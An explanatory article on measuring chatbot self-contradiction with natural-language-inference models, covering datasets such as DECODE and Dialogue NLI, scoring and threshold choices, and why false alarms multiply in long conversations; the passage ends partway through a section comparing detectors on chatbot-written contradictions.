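# Auditing chatbot consistency with natural-language-inference models: what the method misses and how to read its scores

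## What is a consistency audit, and what does an NLI model contribute to it?

A consistency audit counts the chatbot replies that contradict something the chatbot said earlier in the same conversation. The auditor collects conversations and compares each reply with the chatbot's previous statements. Doing this by hand is slow, so auditors often use a natural-language-inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates how likely they are to contradict each other. The count depends on how accurate the classifier is and on how the auditor decides which estimates count as contradictions.

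*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the DECODE benchmark for contradiction detection, gives a typical example. Asked what it does for a living, a chatbot answers that it is a stay-at-home mom. Asked how many kids it has, it replies that it has none yet but plans on getting married soon. Most people notice the conflict at once because they know that a stay-at-home mother has children, though neither reply simply negates the other. An auditor would use an NLI model to make this kind of inference, which a search for matching words would miss.

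The bots in that study are old, but newer models have the same problem. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had large language models play patients, students and chat partners. The models were often inconsistent, even though the prompts included a reminder at every step to stay in role.

### What counts as a self-contradiction

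A self-contradiction is a reply that conflicts with something the same chatbot said earlier in the conversation, whether or not either statement is true. A bot that tells a user twice that Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong but consistent. If it says Sydney and later Canberra, it has contradicted itself, even though the later answer is right. In *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) call a conflict with an outside source, such as a knowledge base, extrinsic, and a conflict within the dialogue intrinsic. Their intrinsic class also includes single utterances that contradict themselves, which a comparison with earlier statements would miss.

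Many chatbots also have an assigned persona, a short description of the character they are to play. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) distinguish contradictions of the persona from contradictions of the bot's own earlier utterances. A bot can easily make one kind without the other. For example, if the persona includes owning a dog and the bot maintains throughout the conversation that it has no pets, those replies all contradict the persona without contradicting each other. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore score the two separately. "Prompt-to-line" consistency is the share of replies that agree with the persona prompt. "Line-to-line" consistency is the share of replies, from the second onwards, that agree with every earlier line by the same speaker.

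Researchers also define "contradiction" differently. Welleck and colleagues include any two utterances when the same persona would be unlikely to say both, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor", although a few people are both. *D-SMART* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares each turn with the whole dialogue history, and its opening example is a bot that contradicts the user. An auditor comparing published contradiction rates should first check what each team counted.

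### The NLI task

NLI is the task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates in meaning to another, the premise. The hypothesis is an *entailment* if it must be true whenever the premise is true, a *contradiction* if it must then be false, and *neutral* otherwise. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) illustrated the labels for their annotators using a photo caption as the premise, "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may not be puppies and there may be no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

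For years NLI served mainly as a test of how well models understood language. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it fell out of use for that purpose once large language models arrived, and that GPT-3 was the only major release to come with an NLI score. Research on open-domain conversation still often treats contradiction detection as an NLI task, with an earlier statement as the premise and the new reply as the hypothesis, as *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) notes.

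This framing assumes, as Welleck and colleagues spell out, that every contradiction in a dialogue is between two sentences. Their method doesn't cover conflicts that appear only when three statements are combined. This restriction gives the auditor a narrow, repeatable question to put to a model, which is why Lei and colleagues turned to NLI. They had been using a general quality score from 1 to 10, assigned by GPT-4, and such a score can stay high when a reply is fluent and persuasive but conflicts with the conversation so far.

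### From a pair of texts to a probability

The NLI models in most of these audits are encoders, networks that turn a text into vectors of numbers and do not write text of their own. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced one of the best-known encoders, gives a recipe that later work has largely kept. The premise and the hypothesis go into the network as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the two texts. The network produces a vector for each position, and the classifier uses only the vector at the front marker, *C*, as its summary of the pair. It multiplies *C* by a table of weights *W* that has one row for each label. The result is one raw number *z* per label, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

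*p*(label) = exp(*z* of that label) / sum of exp(*z*) over all the labels

Suppose the raw numbers for a pair are 2.0 for contradiction, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for entailment. The probabilities are then 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The network was first trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then trains it on pairs that people have labelled, adjusting the weights so that the correct label gets a higher probability.

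The difference between entailment and neutral matters little in an audit, because a reply that repeats an earlier statement and a reply on a new subject are both consistent with that statement. For DECODE, Nie and colleagues relabelled every entailment and neutral pair in the existing NLI data as "non-contradiction" before training a model with two outputs. Another option is to keep three outputs and use the probability of contradiction as the score. Welleck and colleagues do this when contradiction is the most likely label and otherwise set the score to zero.

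These choices can change the verdict on a reply. Suppose a pair has probabilities of 0.45 for contradiction, 0.30 for neutral and 0.25 for entailment. Contradiction is the most likely label, but it is less likely than the other two combined, which total 0.55. Lei and colleagues use another formula: they subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, add one, and halve the result. A reply scores 1 if entailment is certain and 0.5 if neutral is certain. A bot that keeps restating itself will therefore look more consistent than one that moves on to new subjects, even if neither has contradicted anything.

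### Where the training pairs come from

NLI models usually learn from some mixture of three English data sets, and in all three people wrote the hypotheses to order.

- **SNLI** (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus) has 570,152 pairs. Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.
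- **MNLI** or MultiNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) has 433,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure but took their premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, among them fiction, government documents and telephone calls.
- **ANLI** (Adversarial NLI) has about 163,000 training pairs. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave writers a passage and a target label and had them try hypotheses until the current model got one wrong, whereupon other people checked that the writer's label was right. The team then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the exercise, for three rounds in all.

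Fine-tuned encoders do very well on MNLI but much worse on ANLI. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, list MNLI accuracies from 84.6% for the smaller version of BERT to 91.1% for the large version of DeBERTa, a later encoder. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured 56.1% for RoBERTa, a related encoder, on ANLI, where guessing would give 33%.

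Part of the gap arises because people asked to write false sentences tend to use words like "not" and "never", so a classifier can often guess the label "contradiction" from the hypothesis alone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test pairs, which ought to make most of them unanswerable, yet RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, compared with 24% on ANLI. High accuracy on MNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognise contradictions in a conversation, where nobody has written the replies to fit a label.

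The data sets also follow a convention about whether two sentences refer to the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if both are about the same event. SNLI largely resolves this by having the two sentences describe the same scene. Statements in a conversation may not share a scene, so a bot that mentions having pasta for dinner and later mentions having soup may be talking about two different evenings.

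### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A *detector* is any model that scores or labels a reply as contradicting the conversation so far, whether or not it is an NLI model. The *contradiction score* is the number between 0 and 1 that a detector assigns to a reply, and a higher score means the reply is more likely to be contradictory. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of a contradiction, because softmax makes the numbers sum to one but does not ensure that nine in ten replies with that score are contradictions. The training data are another reason for caution, because roughly a third of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI are contradictions, a far larger share than in conversations.

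The auditor picks a *threshold*, flags every reply that scores above it, and counts the flagged replies. Nie and colleagues use 0.5 by default, as many others do. The *base rate* is the share of checked replies that really are contradictions. In the raw human-bot conversations they collected for DECODE, 381 of 8,933 utterances were contradictions, a base rate of 4.3%, even though they had told some participants to try to make the bots contradict themselves.

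"Really are" here means that human annotators judged them so, and annotators disagree. Williams and colleagues collected five labels for each pair in MNLI's test and development sets, and all five matched for only 58.2% of the pairs.

Once a threshold is set, each reply falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a contradiction that the detector flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is a consistent reply that it flags, and a true negative is one that it does not flag. The counts below apply a worked example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) to an imaginary audit of 1,000 replies with a base rate of 10%.

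| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Consistent replies | 90 (false positives, FP) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Five common measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all replies that the detector gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) = 890/1,000 = 0.890
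- Precision, the share of flagged replies that really are contradictions: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/170 = 0.471
- Recall, the share of real contradictions that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.800
- False-alarm rate, the share of consistent replies that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 90/900 = 0.100
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160/270 = 0.593

The same detector can look good or poor depending on which figure you quote. It flags four in five contradictions and one in ten consistent replies, yet more than half of its flags are wrong.

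Accuracy is the least useful of the five for an audit. A rule that never flags anything would be correct on 95.7% of the DECODE utterances without finding a single contradiction. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores true negatives. If the imaginary audit included another 1,000 consistent replies and the detector correctly left them all unflagged, accuracy would rise from 0.890 to 0.945 and F1 would stay at 0.593. F1 is also a harmonic mean, so it is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average (0.635 here) is, and high recall cannot fully make up for poor precision.

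All five measures depend on the threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, contrast such single-threshold measures with threshold-free ones, which summarise a detector's performance over every possible threshold and depend only on how the scores rank the replies. The best known is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen contradiction scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent reply, counting ties as half. Squaring every contradiction score, for example, would lower a reply's score from 0.6 to 0.36 and remove its flag at a threshold of 0.5. Recall could fall, but the order of the replies and the AUROC would not change. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall, also depends only on the order. Both measures require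 graded scores, but some detectors output only yes or no.

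## How does an NLI model check a reply against the conversation so far?

An NLI model compares two texts, but a reply twenty messages into a conversation could contradict any of several earlier statements. The auditor can either join the whole history into one long premise or compare the reply with the earlier statements one at a time. This choice affects which contradictions the audit catches and how many false alarms it raises, and it matters more as conversations get longer.

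### Turning persona facts into training pairs

Welleck and colleagues compared sentences one pair at a time, and they needed pairs that resembled conversation to train a model. They started from Persona-Chat, a collection of chats in which each crowdworker played a character described in a few sentences. Labelling hundreds of thousands of pairs by hand would have been expensive, so they had crowdworkers summarise each of the 10,832 persona sentences as a triple of a subject, a relation from a fixed list and an object. "I have a pet dog" becomes (I, have_pet, dog). A program then attached a sentence's triple to a chat message if the speaker's persona included that sentence and the message either contained the object or used very similar words.

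Once sentences had triples, simple rules could supply the labels:

- Two sentences with the same triple count as an entailment.
- A pair is neutral if the message has no triple (a greeting, say), if the two facts come from the same persona, or if the relations are ones the team assumed to be independent, such as owning a car and having pets.
- A pair is a contradiction if the relations are opposed (liking and disliking cooking), if the objects clash (being short and being tall), or if a number has changed (three sisters and four sisters).

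This gave the Dialogue NLI data set 310,110 training pairs. The rules are easy to apply but crude. When three people labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, at least two of them agreed with the rule on only 12,376, or 75%. For contradictions based on clashing objects, the largest group, the figure was 67%. The rules treat any two different previous jobs as a contradiction, for example, though many people have had several. The team removed the pairs that failed this check from its cleaned test set but did not check the training pairs, so a model trained on them may learn to flag a bot for saying it used to be a teacher and also used to be a nurse.

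Training on dialogue greatly improved accuracy. InferSent, a network from before BERT, scored 89.96% on the cleaned test set after training on Dialogue NLI, but 47.03% after training on SNLI's photo captions. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.96%. The gap between the two trained models probably comes partly from how Dialogue NLI defines a contradiction, since nothing in SNLI would teach a model that being a lawyer contradicts being a doctor.

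### Using the model to choose replies

Welleck and colleagues also used their best NLI model, ESIM, to make a chatbot more consistent. The chatbot scored a list of candidate replies, the NLI model compared each candidate with every sentence of the persona, and candidates that contradicted the persona lost points:

new score = *s* − λ(*s*₁ − *s*ₖ) × *c*

Here *s* is the candidate's original score, *s*₁ and *s*ₖ are the original scores of the candidates ranked first and *k*th, and *c* is the contradiction score for the persona sentence that the candidate most clearly contradicts. The team set λ to 1 and *k* to 10, so a top-ranked reply with a contradiction score of 1 would drop to the tenth candidate's original score.

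They tested this on lists of 31 candidates, ten of which contradicted the persona. Re-ranking reduced how often the chatbot's first choice was a contradiction from 32.5% to 9.0% in cases about what the character has, from 17.6% to 4.1% in those about likes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% in those about personal attributes. The test favoured the method because the team chose the contradictory candidates using the same kind of triples that supplied the training labels.

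The improvement was smaller when people chatted with the bots, in 100 conversations for each version. Annotators marked 23% of messages as contradictions without re-ranking and 19% with it. After a statistical adjustment for harsh and lenient annotators, the estimates were 25% and 16%. Annotators also marked contradictions of the bot's earlier messages, but the re-ranking checked replies only against the persona. An audit of self-contradiction has to compare replies with those earlier messages.

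### DECODE: contradictions written on purpose

Nie and colleagues built DECODE to cover contradictions of anything a speaker said earlier, whether or not it was a personal fact. They took snippets from four collections of human conversation: Wizard of Wikipedia, EmpatheticDialogues, Blended Skill Talk and ConvAI2. Crowdworkers continued each snippet with one or two messages so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said before. They also marked the messages involved in the contradiction as supporting evidence.

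Workers had to classify five test dialogues correctly to qualify. Each could write at most 20 examples, which kept a few people's habits from dominating the data. Together they produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues.

Three other people then checked 6,313 of these. All three saw a contradiction in 4,121 cases (65%), two did in 1,211, one in 497 and none in 484. Only the unanimous cases went into the development and test sets. The training set consists of unverified examples, and if these resemble the checked ones, most readers would reject about 16% of its "contradictions".

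For every contradictory dialogue, the team added a consistent one from the same collections, matching the overall distribution of lengths. The training, development and test splits have 27,184, 4,026 and 4,216 dialogues, and each is balanced, so guessing at random would be right half the time.

Nie and colleagues also wanted to know whether a detector trained on human writing would work on chatbots. They had people talk to a range of bots and mark the bots' self-contradictions, and three more people verified each label. The resulting test set has 764 human-bot dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction.

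### Two ways to input a conversation

Call the messages so far *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ and the reply to be checked *u*ₙ. The classifier *f* takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability of contradiction. In the whole-history design, which Nie and colleagues call "unstructured", the premise is everything said so far:

score = *f*([*u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁], *u*ₙ)

A marker before each message shows who is speaking. The classifier has to learn which messages matter, and that a bot can disagree with the user's opinions without contradicting itself.

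The utterance-based design builds that knowledge in. It collects the set *S* of earlier messages by the speaker of the reply, compares the reply with each of them separately, and keeps the highest result:

score = max { *f*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ) : *u*ᵢ in *S* }

Suppose a bot has made three earlier statements, and the NLI model scores the new reply 0.03, 0.91 and 0.12 for contradiction against them. The reply's contradiction score is the highest of the three, 0.91, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the audit flags the reply. The auditor can also see that the second statement produced the highest score and is the one to check, which a single score for the whole history would not show.

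Taking the maximum makes sense because one conflict makes a reply contradictory, however many other statements it agrees with. The line-to-line score of Abdulhai and colleagues follows the same logic but uses a large language model instead of an NLI model to judge each pair.

### What Nie and colleagues found

The table gives accuracies for RoBERTa with both designs. "All" means SNLI, MNLI, the third round of ANLI, Dialogue NLI and DECODE together.

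| Training data | Whole history, main test | Whole history, human-bot | Utterance-based, main test | Utterance-based, human-bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI + MNLI | – | – | 77.40% | 73.17% |
| ANLI (round 3) | 82.21% | 59.69% | 81.59% | 70.52% |
| Dialogue NLI | 57.19% | 60.34% | 76.54% | 75.26% |
| All except DECODE | 84.42% | 61.91% | 86.67% | 77.36% |
| DECODE | 96.85% | 70.03% | 93.19% | 84.69% |
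| All | 97.46% | 77.09% | 94.19% | 83.64% |

Training data made a large difference. With the utterance-based design, RoBERTa reached 93.19% on the main test after training on DECODE, but 77.40% after training on SNLI and MNLI, which together have several times as many labels as DECODE. Training on Dialogue NLI did no better on the main test than training on those two, even though Dialogue NLI comes from real chats, perhaps because it is mostly about personal facts. An auditor who applies a general NLI model to a chatbot should expect results closer to 77% than to 93%.

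Which design does better depends on the test. When the training data included DECODE, the whole-history design did better on the main test. On the human-bot dialogues it did worse with every set of training data, by 7 to 15 points. After training on DECODE alone, it scored 70.03%, against 84.69% for the utterance-based design, a difference of 112 dialogues out of 764, which is too many to attribute to chance. The gap between 84.69% and 83.64% at the bottom of the last column is only eight dialogues, so it is weak evidence on whether adding the other data sets helps or hurts.

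The choice of encoder also mattered more on the human-bot test than on the main test. With the utterance-based design and DECODE training, Electra and BART scored 93.17% and 94.47% on the main test, about the same as RoBERTa. On the human-bot test they scored 80.76% and 79.19%, lower than RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa benefited from more varied text in its original training.

All of these accuracies come from balanced sets. In the raw conversations, where contradictions are rare, more than three-quarters of the best detector's flags were wrong.

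### Removing the contradicted statement

A whole-history classifier that scores 97% on one test and 70% on another may have learned something other than how to spot contradictions. To check, Nie and colleagues took contradictory test dialogues and deleted the messages that annotators had marked as supporting evidence, but kept the final message. They also deleted the adjacent message from the other speaker so that the two still took turns.

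In one example, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver disgusting, then says that it sounds delicious. Without the first remark, the second no longer contradicts anything. All 2,011 edited dialogues should now count as consistent, so a detector that compares the final message with the history should stop flagging them.

After the contradicted statement was removed from the dialogues, the utterance-based detector classified 78.4% of them correctly. The whole-history detector classified 34.4% correctly, so it still flagged almost two thirds of them.

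Since the final message was still present, the whole-history detector must have been relying heavily on cues in it or in how it fitted the rest of the conversation. DECODE's construction makes such cues likely, because crowdworkers wrote every contradictory ending on request, while the consistent endings came from existing conversations. People asked to contradict themselves may be blunter than usual or change the subject abruptly, and a classifier can learn to recognise that. The same weakness lets a model guess many MNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. In the human-bot test, a chatbot wrote both kinds of ending, so the cue no longer helps, which fits the whole-history detector's 27-point drop.

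The utterance-based design gives the classifier less opportunity to learn this shortcut, because it trains on pairs of messages sampled from the dialogues. If a contradictory ending appears in some pairs with the statement it contradicts and in others with an unrelated one, its wording alone can't determine the label. The utterance-based detector still flags 21.6% of the edited dialogues, so some of the problem remains. A few of those flags may be correct, since an annotator could have missed a second statement that the ending contradicts.

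Nie and colleagues ran another test in which they inserted two random messages between the contradictory ones. The correct label is still "contradiction", so a detector that judged the final message by its style would pass. Checking a new detector for this fault requires a test that changes the correct label, such as the deletion test.

### What a pair leaves out

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier comparing isolated pairs of the bot's messages can't use anything the other speaker said. Suppose a user asks "Do you have a dog?", the bot answers "Yes", and ten messages later the bot says it has never owned a pet. The bot's two statements conflict only when "Yes" is read with the user's question, which the classifier doesn't see.

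Such cases are common enough to matter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built *CDConv*, a benchmark of 12,000 Chinese conversations, and found that modelling the context properly was critical for detecting contradictions. *VISTA* (2025), which splits replies into separate claims, likewise reports much better detection when the model also receives the full dialogue.

Context can also show that an apparent contradiction is harmless. Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, describe a user who asks an assistant about a slogan for a coffee brand and then asks it to change the slogan. When the assistant describes the new slogan, it contradicts what it said about the old one, but it is doing what the user wanted. Their system detects such requests and removes the outdated facts before checking for contradictions. The utterance-based design does not check the user's requests and keeps every earlier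 statement in *S* for the rest of the conversation.

One compromise would be to attach the user's preceding message to each of the bot's statements, so that "Yes" comes with its question. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) offers some indirect support for using slightly longer premises. It used NLI models to check summaries against news articles, and its best method worked about as well with two article sentences at a time as with one. The method did worse with whole paragraphs when the NLI model had been trained only on MNLI.

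### The cost of taking the maximum

The utterance-based design needs only one mistaken pair to flag a consistent reply, and each new message from the bot adds another pair to every later comparison. Let *q* be the false-alarm rate per pair, meaning the share of non-contradictory pairs that score above the threshold. If errors on different pairs are independent, a consistent reply avoids a flag only when all *n* of its pairs do, which has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Therefore:

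chance of a wrong flag = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per pair, the chance grows as follows:

| Earlier statements by the bot | Chance that a consistent reply is flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

If a classifier correctly clears 99% of pairs that don't contradict each other, it would still wrongly flag about two in five consistent replies when each is compared with 50 earlier statements. To wrongly flag only 5% of them, the auditor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per pair, and a threshold high enough to achieve that would probably miss many real contradictions.

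Assuming that the model wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs is not especially pessimistic. *FACTTRACK* (2024) describes an NLI model for finding contradictory facts in story outlines. Fifty outlines produced 856,748 pairs of facts, and the paper estimates from GPT-4's labels that 2.98% were contradictions. At a threshold of 0.2359, the model had 60% precision and 60% recall on a test set labelled by GPT-4. If that test set had the same share of contradictions, the model wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the consistent pairs.

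Errors on different pairs are correlated. Every pair contains the same reply, so if its wording tends to trigger false contradictions (because it includes "never", for instance), it may do so against many earlier statements. The earlier statements also resemble each other. If a bot has mentioned its sister six times, the classifier may make the same mistake on all six pairs.

When errors cluster like this, fewer replies are wrongly flagged than the formula predicts for the same average rate. If one reply in ten has wording that gives it a 10% false-alarm rate per pair, and the other nine never cause a false alarm, the average is still 1%. After 10 earlier statements, 6.5% of consistent replies would be flagged, and after 50 it would be 9.9%, far below the formula's 39.5%. Growth then levels off because nearly all the replies that can cause a false alarm have already been flagged. The formula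 is best used to show that false alarms increase as a conversation gets longer. To find out by how much, an auditor has to have people check flagged replies from early and late in the same conversations.

This problem affects comparisons between chatbots whose conversations differ in length. *Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) compared human chats from Persona-Chat, which average 15.6 messages, with chats simulated by the language model Qwen3 30B, which average 32.3. If each speaker wrote half the messages, and the NLI model wrongly flagged 1% of message pairs with independent errors, taking the maximum would flag about 3% of consistent human messages and 7% of Qwen's. Qwen would look about twice as inconsistent only because its conversations were longer.

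Bao and colleagues avoid most of this by using a different measure. They report the share of pairs that their classifier, trained on Dialogue NLI, labels as contradictions, so extra pairs increase the denominator as well as the count. They also compare messages only within a five-turn window and ignore any contradiction with a confidence below 0.7. Because of the window, their measure misses a contradiction between a bot's second message and its fortieth.

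### Evidence from longer texts

The DECODE results can't show how serious this is in long conversations. The raw human-bot chats average fewer than 12 messages, so a typical reply can contradict only a few earlier messages from the same speaker. Direct evidence on longer chats is scarce, and the most useful measurements come from documents.

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, tested an NLI model on legal contracts averaging 80 sentences. When the model was given a short claim and only the relevant sentences, its F1 on contradictions was 0.661. When it scored every sentence in the contract and the strongest score determined the prediction, F1 fell to 0.257. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the added sentences, because the easier test also left out claims that the contract neither supported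 nor contradicted. Still, a long list of irrelevant sentences gives a classifier many chances to make a mistake, whether they come from a contract or a conversation.

A second pass recovered part of the loss, raising F1 to 0.404. It joins the five sentences with the highest contradiction scores and the five with the highest entailment scores into one premise, then runs the same model again. Training the model on contracts as well helped more, bringing F1 to 0.521 even without the second pass. An auditor could try the same approach with a chatbot, using the scores for individual pairs to find the most suspicious earlier statements and then checking the reply against those statements together.

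Joining the whole conversation into one premise is risky because encoders usually accept only about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut off anything beyond that. On news documents longer than this limit, Schuster and colleagues had an F1 of 0.21 for recognising supported claims when they used the document as a single premise, and 0.41 when they split it into sentences and took the strongest scores. Shil and Samui similarly argue that NLI models miss contradictions in dialogue when the evidence is buried in a long history. But none of the five baseline evaluators in their comparison is an NLI classifier that works on pairs, so their results don't show how much of the problem pairing would solve.

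Laban and colleagues looked for an alternative to taking the maximum score, which they call "highly sensitive to extrema". Their basic method gives each summary sentence its highest entailment score against any sentence of the article, so one mistakenly high score can make an unsupported sentence look supported. In a contradiction audit, the same kind of error can make a consistent reply look contradictory. Their improved version counts how many scores fall into each of 50 ranges and learns how much weight to give each range. Average balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent summaries equal weight, rose from 72.1% to 74.4%. A similar method might help with dialogue, though it would still have to count one real contradiction among fifty harmless pairs.

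*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models' fidelity to an assigned persona declines steadily over a dialogue, especially when the user is trying to get a task done. So if an audit flags more replies late in a conversation, some of the increase may be real drift and some may come from the growing number of comparisons. One way to separate the two is to compare every reply with the same number of earlier statements, such as five chosen at random. The audit will miss more contradictions, but having more pairs to check will no longer raise the flag rate.

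## What do NLI models wrongly flag, and which contradictions do they miss?

NLI models make mistakes on single pairs of statements, and these mistakes add up in long conversations. Sometimes a model flags a contradiction when the bot is talking about two different things or has changed its answer for a good reason. It also misses real contradictions, often because they depend on something outside the pair, such as the user's question.

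### Two statements about different things

Suppose a bot says, "The museum had no café," and a few messages later, "We had lunch in the museum café." If it means two different museums, it hasn't contradicted itself, but an NLI model may well flag the pair because most NLI training data is built on the assumption that both texts describe the same situation. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "reference determinacy".

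To test how this affects a model, the team took claims from two fact-checking data sets, FEVER and VitaminC, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each. A RoBERTa model trained on NLI data then labelled every pair of a claim and a sentence from its passages. The team sampled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled as entailments or contradictions even though the sentence came from the wrong Wikipedia page, and labelled 1,143 of them by hand. In this test set, called RefNLI, 905 pairs are neutral, 66 are contradictions, 37 are entailments and 135 are ambiguous. In one ambiguous pair, the sentence dates "his" debut as a director to 2009, which conflicts with the claim only if "he" is the director named in the claim.

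Chen and colleagues fine-tuned another model, T5-large, on five NLI data sets combined and tested it on RefNLI. Its contradiction precision was 15.76% and its recall 92.42%. Excluding ambiguous pairs, these percentages imply that the model flagged 387 pairs as contradictions, 61 of them correctly. It wrongly flagged about 35% of the pairs that were not contradictions.

Its AUROC was 90.91 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so real contradictions usually scored higher than other pairs. The precision figure comes from giving each pair its most probable label. A stricter threshold would have removed some of the false alarms but also lowered recall.

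Error rates on ordinary pairs should be lower than these. RefNLI includes only pairs that an NLI model had already flagged or judged an entailment, so it contains a high share of likely mistakes. The same filter inflates recall, because it excludes contradictions that RoBERTa had called neutral. The pairs also come from fact-checking, where a claim about one person can easily be paired with a sentence about another. In a chat, the bot's "I" refers to the same speaker each time, so statements about its age or home town should cause less of this confusion than statements about "the film" or "my friend".

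Precision varied with the training data but was always low. It was 8.40% with SNLI alone, 10.91% with MNLI alone and 19.04% with ANLI alone. Chen and colleagues note that ANLI's procedure arguably enforced the same-situation assumption least, but the data sets differ in many other ways. They also tried discarding entailment and contradiction pairs whose two texts shared few words, reasoning that these pairs probably got their labels because of the assumption. Precision rose from 15.76% to 20.29%, so about four in five flags were still wrong, and recall fell to 84.85%.

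### A model trained on the wrong kind of text

In *BOTSTALK*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) report that an NLI model labelled about half of all the utterances in their chatbot system contradictory. Several specialised bots each propose the next message of a conversation, and the model rejects any proposal that contradicts the background texts, which include personas, a topic and a description of someone's situation. The model was RoBERTa trained on MNLI, where its accuracy was 90.59%.

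Kim and colleagues take this as evidence of real inconsistency. Each bot could read only its own background text, and according to the model, about 70% of the flagged utterances conflicted with a text the bot hadn't seen. Some of these conflicts must be real, but a bot that hasn't read a text will mostly say things unrelated to it, which should count as neutral. Half also looks high compared with the 23% of messages that annotators marked as contradictions when Welleck and colleagues tested a persona chatbot.

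The paper's own example shows how little can count as a contradiction. The persona says "I wear sneakers everyday", and the proposed reply mentions trouble with torn sandals yesterday. Most people wouldn't call that a contradiction, since someone who wears sneakers every day can also own sandals.

So half is a flag rate, and nobody knows how many of the flags are wrong, though there is good reason to suspect that many are, given the MNLI training data. Annotators wrote each MNLI hypothesis while looking at its premise, so even the neutral pairs share a subject. A chat message about shoes paired with a persona line about children is unlike almost anything in that data, but the model still has to choose one of its three labels. Kim and colleagues considered Dialogue NLI but rejected it as biased towards one of the three collections they were combining.

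### Contradictions that chatbots make

A different problem with detectors trained on conversation is that people wrote most of the contradictions in their training data. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, collected contradictions that chatbots had produced. They took human conversations that ended in a follow-up question and had eight bots answer it. In one, a speaker has hurt a toe doing ballet and the partner asks how often the speaker practises. A bot answering for the injured speaker writes, "I have never done ballet, but I love the music."

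Three people judged each reply against the earlier statement. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them saw a conflict, and as consistent only if none did. This gave 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies. The team then trained RoBERTa on different datasets and compared the resulting detectors. Each detector checks one pair of utterances at a time. The chatbot column below averages their results over the eight bots. Every test is balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

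| Training data | Human-written contradictions (DECODE) | Chatbot replies (Sato and colleagues) | Human-bot chats (DECODE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI + MNLI | 77.7% | 63.0% | 72.9% |
| ANLI (round 3) | 79.0% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Dialogue NLI | 77.1% | 57.2% | 73.6% |
| DECODE, half | 95.2% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| DECODE, all | 95.8% | 61.3% | 82.9% |
| Chatbot replies | 84.2% | 74.9% | 78.7% |

The detector trained on half of DECODE was nearly perfect on contradictions that people wrote, but on the chatbots' replies it scored between 54.0% and 65.5%, depending on the bot. On average, it did slightly worse on these replies than the detector trained only on SNLI and MNLI. Training on chatbot replies raised the range to 69.0–80.0%. The team always left the tested bot's replies out of the training data, so the gain can't come from learning that bot's habits.

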